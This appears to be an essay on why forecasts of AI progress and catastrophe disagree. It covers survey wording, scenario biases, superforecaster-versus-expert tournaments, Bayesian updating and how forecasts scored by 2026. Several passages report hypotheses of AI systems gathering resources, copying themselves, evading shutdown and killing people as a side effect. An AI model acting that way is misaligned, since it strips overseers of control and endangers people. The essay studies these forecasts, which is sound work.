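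One of the institute's researchers later described this as a problem with measuring very low probabilities, separate from the general effects of wording. That seems right, because a forecaster choosing between 40 and 60 per cent cannot be wrong by a factor of thousands. The finding matters most for forecasts of catastrophe and least for questions like whether AI will pass a certain test by next year.

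AI Impacts collected its best-known figure for catastrophe in percentages. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Grace and colleagues also tried three more direct wordings, which gave medians of 5 or 10 per cent:

- 47 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to future AI advances causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.
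- 51 per cent gave at least that chance to the same outcome when the question specified that people would be unable to control the AI.
- 41 per cent gave at least that chance to AI causing the outcome within the next 100 years.

The version of the question that specified losing control of AI got slightly higher answers than the general version. It should have got lower ones, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but psychologists would expect naming a cause to raise the answers.

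### A share of votes and a probability

The institute had a different problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the first survey in 2025, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The organisers then asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow progress. The institute initially presented the 23 per cent figure as the chance of rapid progress.

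Critics objected that panellists had forecast a share of votes, which is different from a probability. A candidate whom everyone expects to get 53 per cent of the vote may have a 90 per cent chance of winning. The same applies here. Let p be the probability that rapid progress will really be the best description, s the share of panellists who will choose it if it is, and e the share who will choose it if it is not. The expected share of votes, v, is then

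v = p × s + (1 − p) × e

and therefore p = (v − e) / (s − e). The table shows what an expected share of 23 per cent implies about p on different assumptions.

| Votes for "rapid" if it is the best match | Votes for "rapid" if it is not | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |

The share of panellists expected to choose a description equals the probability that it comes true if the panel will be unanimous and right. If panellists will disagree about what happened, the probability could be much higher or lower than the share. The match also depends on respondents having reported the average share they expected, rather than the most likely one. Someone who sees a 60 per cent chance of progress so rapid that everybody will recognise it, and otherwise expects no votes for that description, expects an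 average share of 60 per cent, but the most likely share is 100 per cent. Either answer would be reasonable, because the question asked only what percentage would choose each description.

The institute had a good reason to ask about votes, because no measurement can settle whether progress was "rapid". The organisers can count votes, so they can score the forecasts and reward the most accurate forecasters. One of the report's authors defended the method on these grounds. But by early December 2025 the institute had changed the wording in the panel's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and in its public summary. Both now describe the 23 per cent as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

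### The most likely year and the median

*AI 2027* caused a similar confusion. The year in its title was the authors' most likely year, but many readers took it for their median. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was at one point around 2031, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Even someone who followed the project closely wrote in an online discussion in autumn 2025 that the scenario was faster than the authors' most likely case, and Lifland had to explain that it was faster than their median.

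The two dates differ because forecasts of waiting times are usually skewed. A milestone can't arrive before today, but it can arrive very late. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster expects a milestone after a median wait of five years. Suppose also that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation, σ, of 0.8. This is called a log-normal distribution, and it gives:

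most likely wait = median × e^(−σ²) = 5 × e^(−0.64) ≈ 2.6 years

average wait = median × e^(σ²/2) = 5 × e^(0.32) ≈ 6.9 years

The same forecast has a most likely date of August 2027, a median at the start of 2030 and an average late in 2031. This forecaster gives 2027 a higher probability than any other year, but only about 14 per cent. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2027, a critic may call the forecast a failure, although the forecaster gave that outcome a 74 per cent chance.

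Stories make the problem worse, because an author who gives every step its most likely length will usually get a total that is too short. For example, a story might have three steps in sequence, each with a 50 per cent chance of taking one year, a 30 per cent chance of taking two and a 20 per cent chance of taking five. If every step takes its most likely time, the story ends after three years. The chance of this is only 12.5 per cent, and the chance that all three steps are finished does not pass 50 per cent until the sixth year, because no step can take less than its most likely time but each could take four years longer.

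The two dates for *AI 2027* itself have since moved closer together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

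### Why detail makes a scenario seem likely

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for both events.

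An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more probable than a suspension alone, because every world with both events is also a world with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by providing a reason for it. A good AI scenario provides such reasons throughout. Readers who check a ten-step story one step at a time may find each step 90 per cent likely given the steps before it, and the whole story nearly as likely, although the chance that all ten happen is only about 35 per cent.

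Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that writing scenarios can distort experts' judgement too. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes experiments in which specialists and other well-informed people considered possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. After imagining in detail how various outcomes could happen, they gave those outcomes higher probabilities. The probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent, even though only one of the outcomes could happen. The flexible thinkers whom Tetlock calls foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the effect was stronger among them because they were good at imagining how almost anything might happen.

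This gives organisers a simple check. If a workshop considers five mutually exclusive futures, the probabilities each participant assigns to them and to "something else" should total 100 per cent. Someone who says 40 per cent for each of the five has been persuaded by all of the stories. The check doesn't work for a single scenario such as *AI 2027*, because readers have no equally detailed alternative to compare it with.

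A good reply in defence of detailed scenarios is that each one represents a family of similar scenarios. If one sequence of events has a one-in-a-thousand chance, but 300 equally likely variations lead to the same kind of ending, that ending has a 30 per cent chance, even though each version is very unlikely. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese theft could happen in May instead of February without much effect on the rest, so showing that the February date is unlikely does little to weaken the scenario. The "race" ending does, however, depend on the AI acquiring goals of its own.

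For this purpose, the best scenario is a typical one, and the single most likely sequence of events may not be typical. Consider 100 tosses of a coin that comes up heads 60 per cent of the time. The most likely sequence is 100 heads in a row, because heads is more likely on every toss. But nearly every real sequence will include about 40 tails. A story without startling events, the problem Lifland described, is unrealistic for the same reason. *AI 2027* partly follows this reasoning. It aims to make the whole course of events realistic, as well as to show what seemed most likely to happen next.

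Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can also make it look less likely than it is. People often judge each step separately, even though the early steps would make the later ones more probable. If the first of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance, and each later step has a 98 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 75 per cent chance. Sceptics who want a low number can always get one by dividing a story into more steps and allowing some doubt about each. The result is reliable only if it uses the probability of each step given the previous ones and includes the other routes to the same ending.

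### Choosing scenarios because they matter

Many authors choose scenarios for reasons other than probability. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to concentrate on AI futures that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have not been adequately prepared for. They compare this with military planning for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, events that officials should prepare for even if they think them unlikely. They also warn planners against relying on futures that merely seem comfortable and probable.

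This is sensible advice, but following it makes the published scenarios a biased sample of possible futures. Suppose 5 per cent of plausible futures are disastrous, and analysts are ten times as likely to write up a disastrous future as a harmless one. Disasters will then make up about 34 per cent of the published scenarios (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95)). A reader who treated the collection as a forecast would overestimate the chance of disaster almost sevenfold. The bias can also go the other way, such as when a company or government publishes mainly futures in which its own plans succeed.

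### Disagreement that remains when the wording is the same

Experts' answers vary widely even when they all answer the same question. AI Impacts notes that individual researchers disagreed a lot about high-level machine intelligence, in addition to the gap between tasks and jobs. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, differences between experts account for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. This split shows that most panellists are unsure of their own forecasts.

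A quarter of the panel's experts expected drugs discovered by AI to bring in at least half of American sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10 per cent or less. Groups can differ too. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AI would be able to do eight-hour software tasks, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

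People can read the same wording and imagine different things. One critic of the panel thought that its slow scenario, in which AI can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, described something close to AGI. Some panellists thought in 2025 that the same scenario had already come true. The critic and these panellists would give different answers about 2030 even if they expected the same technology. Some of the disagreement that remains when everyone is asked the same question may therefore still come from how they interpret it.

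Questions about test scores leave less room for this. Epoch AI looked at a survey in which people forecast how AI would score on various benchmarks in 2025. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests that people with later dates may expect the same scores but doubt that the scores show how close AI is to matching people. Its example is Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. The two could agree on every benchmark forecast and still be decades apart on AGI, so rewording the benchmark questions would not bring them closer.

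## Different starting assumptions and why debate moves them so little

Researchers have twice organised long debates over forecasts of whether AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100. Both times the participants argued for weeks or months and hardly changed their minds. This suggests that experts don't disagree about AI only because they have seen different evidence, since a long and well-organised debate should then have brought them closer together.

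### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters. The rest were specialists, including AI researchers, graduate students of synthetic biology and people who study existential risk at think tanks. The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so anyone with a convincing argument had a reason to share it.

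In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, says the experts put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent. The specialists were more pessimistic about every threat, but the gap was widest for AI, and neither group persuaded the other to change its forecasts much. We also can't tell from their records which group to believe, because Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found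 them about equally accurate overall on short-term questions.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues acknowledge in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that several people blamed the tournament itself for how little the debate changed participants' views. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and another thought the discussion had dwindled over the months.

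### Eight weeks with 22 people

Rosenberg and colleagues had already run a second study, in April and May 2023, that partly addressed these criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had given AI extinction less than a 1 per cent chance in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

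The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The sceptics read a series of essays on the dangers of AI and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's view.

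| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. These three would probably have changed their forecasts without the study. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

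Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason debate moved participants so little. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each side's list of its opponents' arguments mostly matched the opponents' own. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics had left out an important argument from the concerned side, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

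Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant an 88 per cent chance, that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of cognitive work. They disagreed about what such AI would do. Concerned participants argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so it might kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else. The sceptics replied that few possible goals require human extinction, and that violence and deception have serious drawbacks. One of them remarked that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to exterminate them all.

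Sceptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill everybody, including people in remote places. This was not their only objection, because the groups also disagreed about a disaster that would leave many survivors. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1 per cent and the other group's was 32 per cent.

### Scoring a crux

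Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four for forecasts of about an hour each. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

A crux is useful only if its answer is still uncertain. Let p be a person's present probability of catastrophe and c the probability that the event happens. Let p₁ be the person's probability of catastrophe if the event happens, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

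H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when a person is certain and highest at 50 per cent. The value of information is the amount by which the answer should reduce it on average:

value of information = H(p) − c × H(p₁) − (1 − c) × H(p₀)

In one of the study's examples, Alice gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance and the event in question a 35 per cent chance. She would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28 per cent if the event happened and lower it to 15.7 per cent if it didn't. The entropy of her forecast, using logarithms to base 10, is 0.217. Learning whether the event happened would reduce this by 0.0045 on average, about 2 per cent of what she would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That was a fairly high score by the study's standards. When Rosenberg and colleagues counted only each participant's own best question, the median score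 was still only about 5 per cent for the concerned group and 10 per cent for the sceptics.

A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how far an answer should narrow the gap between two people. The best question on this score was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants they call Blake and Yael:

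- Blake, a sceptic, gives catastrophe 0.2 per cent and would hardly move either way.
- Yael gives it 22.9 per cent and would go up to 30.5 per cent after a yes or down to 19.4 per cent after a no.
- The gap of 22.7 points would therefore grow to about 30.3 points after a yes and shrink to 19.2 after a no.
- Averaging the odds they give to a yes makes its probability about 22 per cent, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

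The best crux would thus narrow the gap by about one percentage point. It would reduce the disagreement by 5.35 per cent on the study's own score, which also compares the logarithms of the probabilities.

The table gives results for six questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in one row may come from different people. The questions are about 2030 unless the table gives another date.

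| Event | Chance it happens: sceptics / concerned | Catastrophe risk if it does | Catastrophe risk if it doesn't | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | 0.1% / 22.8% | 5% smaller |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.2% / 40% | 0.12% / 18.9% | 2% smaller |
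| Median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% | 0.02% / 16.7% | 1% smaller |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% / 25% | 0.1% / 25% | 0.1% / 25% | Almost unchanged |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 2% / 43% | 0.5% / 26% | 0.1% / 19.8% | 5% larger |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 6% | 0.1% / 32.4% | 10% larger |

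Sceptics would become about ten times as worried if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but they thought this very unlikely. Most of the expected narrowing of the gap between the two groups comes from the case where evaluators don't find them for years and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried.

Among the questions for 2030, each group would learn most from whether people it already trusted changed their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted alignment researchers. The median sceptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers became less worried. One sceptic explained that because these researchers reasoned so differently from him and had failed to convince him so far, he saw little reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

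Evidence from this decade may still be useful despite the low scores, because nobody gave forecasts for several of the events happening together, and better questions may exist. Arithmetic also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance today cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising that to 1 per cent or more, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent already accounts for the whole 0.1 per cent.

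### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale because of AI.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
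| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The groups nearly agree about the total risk but expect the danger at different times. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". The sceptics' figures for each period add up to more than their total because each is a separate median.

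Sceptics expected the long delay partly because some important tasks might go on needing people, as driving has, and because robots might improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without coming into wide use, compared with 4 per cent in the concerned group. Much of the dispute about extinction is therefore about takeoff speed and deployment pace, though the wider definition of harm also helped to bring the groups together.

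### How the same evidence can widen a gap

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. At the end of the collaboration, the concerned group put the probability of the danger at 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25. The sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, or odds of about 0.0012, so the groups' odds differed by a factor of about 208. Suppose both groups then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 for the claim that the danger is real. The sceptics' odds rise to 0.012, a probability of about 1.2 per cent. The concerned group's odds rise to 2.5, a probability of about 71 per cent.

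| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (reassuring) | 0.01% | 2.4% | 2 |
| 1 (uninformative) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

In every row, both groups update correctly and agree completely about what the evidence means. Even so, the percentage-point gap between their probabilities more than triples when the likelihood ratio is 10, and it starts to shrink only once the ratio passes about 58. An onlooker could easily conclude that the evidence had polarised them. Reassuring evidence would narrow the gap and seem to reconcile them, but their odds would still differ by a factor of 208.

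The odds are therefore a better test of whether a debate has worked. Over the eight weeks, the factor between the groups' median odds fell from about 333 to 208, a larger change than the raw percentages suggest, though events outside the study caused some of it. The sceptics could also still be persuaded. Three independent pieces of evidence, two with a likelihood ratio of 10 and one with a ratio of 2, would bring them almost to where the concerned group is now. A discussion of arguments that both sides already know is unlikely to supply evidence that strong.

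In practice, people also disagree about likelihood ratios. Ten of the 22 participants thought a year of 15 per cent economic growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Both groups were split. Some participants took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was near. So even people with the same prior could move apart after seeing the same growth figures.

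### Where the starting assumptions come from

One way to form a prior is to ask how often something happened in similar cases, but the result depends on which cases count as similar. Suppose one person starts from the fact that humanity has survived for about 3,000 centuries. A simple rule for events that have never happened in n trials puts the chance of extinction at 1/(n + 2), or about 0.03 per cent a century. Another person looks at what happened to large animals when a more intelligent species, humans, reached their continent. If 20 species in every 100 died out, that person's estimate is 20 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but the two people are already further apart than the groups in the study, before either has considered how AI works.

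The sceptics generally started from the view that the world changes slowly, and several pointed to technologies that had spread more slowly than people expected. One compared the scenarios of doom to the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Concerned participants preferred to compare AI to a more capable species, as humans were to the mammoths they hunted. Neither comparison fits well, because humanity has never lived alongside machines more intelligent than people, and people design AI systems, which no species did with its rivals.

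Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Many sceptics listed the steps that would have to happen for AI to kill everyone and multiplied their probabilities. Four steps with a 20 per cent chance each give a 0.16 per cent chance of catastrophe. Concerned participants more often listed what would have to go right. Three requirements with a 93 per cent chance each give an 80 per cent chance of survival, leaving a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Neither calculation relies on an outlandish assumption. The results differ because the first method counts any possibility missing from its list as survival, while the second counts it as catastrophe.

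CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* describes a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. Someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every possible star will put it at 4/6. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind. If so, a single percentage for AI risk partly reflects how a person treats what is unknown.

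The argument over the burden of proof was still going on in November 2026. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi had called it baseless to say that AI will probably surpass people by 2030, because nobody can specify the operations by which machines would build something smarter than us. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) objects that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever predict an invention without already knowing how to make it. He is right that a technology can be possible even if nobody yet knows how to build it, but showing that AI is likely to surpass people by 2030 takes a separate argument.

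In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) defends a low prior on superintelligence within a few years, arguing that crazy things rarely happen and that this would bring the fastest transformation in history. But he finds no sceptical argument decisive. He thinks the best ones show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, and change the world more gradually, than its most excited followers expect, not that these people are wrong about the direction of change. The sceptics in the collaboration held much the same position when they put most of the danger after 2100.

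The groups also differed in how far they trusted long chains of reasoning. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", whereas concerned participants were more willing to follow an argument through several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference might come from what each group had to argue rather than from temperament. People who expect the future to resemble the past can cite the past as evidence, but anyone who expects a break with it needs a theory. Another reader agreed but thought this was no defence, because most long arguments about the future turn out to be wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. To test whether temperament explains the difference, researchers would have to see whether the same people trust long arguments on other subjects, which Rosenberg and colleagues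 list as a question for future work.

### Why a compromise is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a sensible position halfway between their view and *AI 2027*'s. Their guide to AI as Normal Technology describes each view as a closely connected set of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, so someone who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything.

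Narayanan and Kapoor also say the two sides disagree about what the cruxes are. Scott Alexander was surprised that they had hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement, which is central to his view but not to theirs. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045 and sees the lack of a detailed scenario as a weakness, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only to people who already accept the team's view.

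This explains why written exchanges achieve so little, but it overstates how far each view must be accepted or rejected as a whole. The same guide says that its arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one set and reject the other. Someone could expect companies to adopt AI slowly and still fear that its developers will lose control of it. A person who is unsure which view is right can also give weight to both without a theory that combines them. Weighting the two groups' forecasts in the collaboration equally, for example, gives a risk of about 10 per cent.

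### Aumann's agreement theorem

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the theorem as showing that people who update by Bayes' rule must end up with identical probabilities if they have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's probabilities and rationality. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, knows that the others know them, and so on without end.

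The theorem works because people can infer something about someone's evidence from the probability they honestly report. Suppose two people start at even odds. One sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and goes to 80 per cent. The other sees independent evidence with a ratio of 0.5 and goes to 33 per cent. If they then tell each other their probabilities but not what they saw, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, multiply the two ratios, and arrive at odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent.

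The collaboration met these conditions only in part:

- **Identical priors.** The participants did not have them, since they started from different comparison classes. Without a shared prior, the other person's number may reveal only where that person began.
- **Known probabilities.** Participants discussed their forecasts at length, so this condition came closest to holding. But some forecasts were unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37 per cent if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. After about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17 per cent.
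- **Known rationality.** Neither group trusted the other's reasoning enough to treat a different number as strong evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues also discarded 13 conditional forecasts, about 2 per cent of the total, because they were logically inconsistent.

The theorem therefore does not show that either group was unreasonable. It suggests that each could usefully ask the other how it arrived at the estimate it held before anyone had argued about AI.

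### Other explanations for the deadlock

The gap in the collaboration was so large partly because of how the organisers chose participants. They wanted one group with estimates below 1 per cent and another with estimates above 10 per cent, so the factor of 208 leaves out everyone in between. The tournament did not select for disagreement, and there the odds of extinction given by AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of about 8. The organisers' selection cannot explain all of the disagreement, though, because the tournament groups also failed to converge. Self-selection may have affected those groups, since people who already think extinction is likely have more reason to specialise in it.

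Social pressure might keep people loyal to their group, which would explain why each group was interested in what its own peers would conclude. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people were interested because, if peers whose judgement they trust change their minds, those peers have probably learned something. The range of answers also counts against strong pressure to conform. By the end, the concerned group's forecasts ran from 2.4 to 55 per cent, and the most worried sceptic's forecast, at 2 per cent, was close to the lowest of these.

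One reader of the online summary argued that the pressures on the two groups are unequal, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent. This is a fair reason to examine the researchers' arguments closely, but it can't show that the arguments are wrong. Superforecasters may also have habits that serve them badly here, because they built their records mostly on questions about the next year or two, where expecting little change often works.

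Weak incentives are a more serious problem. Nobody can reward a forecaster in 2100 for having been right in 2022, and the collaboration paid people by the hour. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are poorly suited to these questions, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins are hard to find. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, as one might expect if people are more careful when they could be proved wrong. Weak incentives could explain why people defend an estimate instead of reconsidering it, but not why one group's estimate was so much higher from the start.

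Stubbornness is also common in ordinary science. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked with their opponents said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said no one's had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Many scientific opponents can run an experiment together, but the 22 participants had only arguments, forecasts and two months of news.

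### What experts thought about the risks in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, so its figures are not estimates of extinction. The table shows the median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

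| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes about 30 per cent of the risk to AI. Participants who gave AI a large share thought it would become involved in every other danger, such as war or disease, while those who gave it a smaller share expected the other dangers to remain serious without it.

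Experts and superforecasters roughly agreed about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the public 35 per cent. So superforecasters think AI will probably do serious harm, though in 2022 they were much less worried than experts about extinction. Some panellists thought events of this size would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which is one reason a forecaster might expect frequent accidents but few catastrophes.

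The panel also forecast slower kinds of damage. The median expert expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, compared with $46 billion if it is slow. If progress is rapid, experts gave about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

These answers give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement about catastrophe could come from disagreement about the pace of AI. Suppose two people accept the panel's figures for 2100 and treat progress as either slow or rapid. If one gives rapid progress a 50 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent, their overall estimates are 6 per cent and 2.8 per cent, and their odds differ by a factor of just over two. Even if one were certain of rapid progress and the other of slow progress, the factor would be only about five. The scenarios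 stop in 2030, and different expectations about later decades could widen the gap. But people whose odds differ by a factor of 208 must also disagree about what powerful AI would do, or about how well people would respond.

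## Whether new evidence has narrowed the disagreement

Forecasters can now check many of the predictions they made about AI between 2022 and early 2026. If experts disagreed mainly because they had seen different evidence, the results should have brought them closer together. Experts have moved closer on some questions about what AI can do. But most results so far on how AI affects the wider world fit everybody's expectations.

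### How the forecasts have scored

The short-term questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave no reason to trust either specialists or superforecasters more, but the groups' accuracy differed more clearly in a comparison limited to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, though not by much. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

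| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
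| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

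Todd's own benchmark forecasts were higher than most, so the typical panellist missed by even more. The LiveCodeBench result should be treated with some caution, because the Forecasting Research Institute reported a top score of 33 per cent at about the same time. If both figures refer to the same 15 hard problems, they differ by only three problems.

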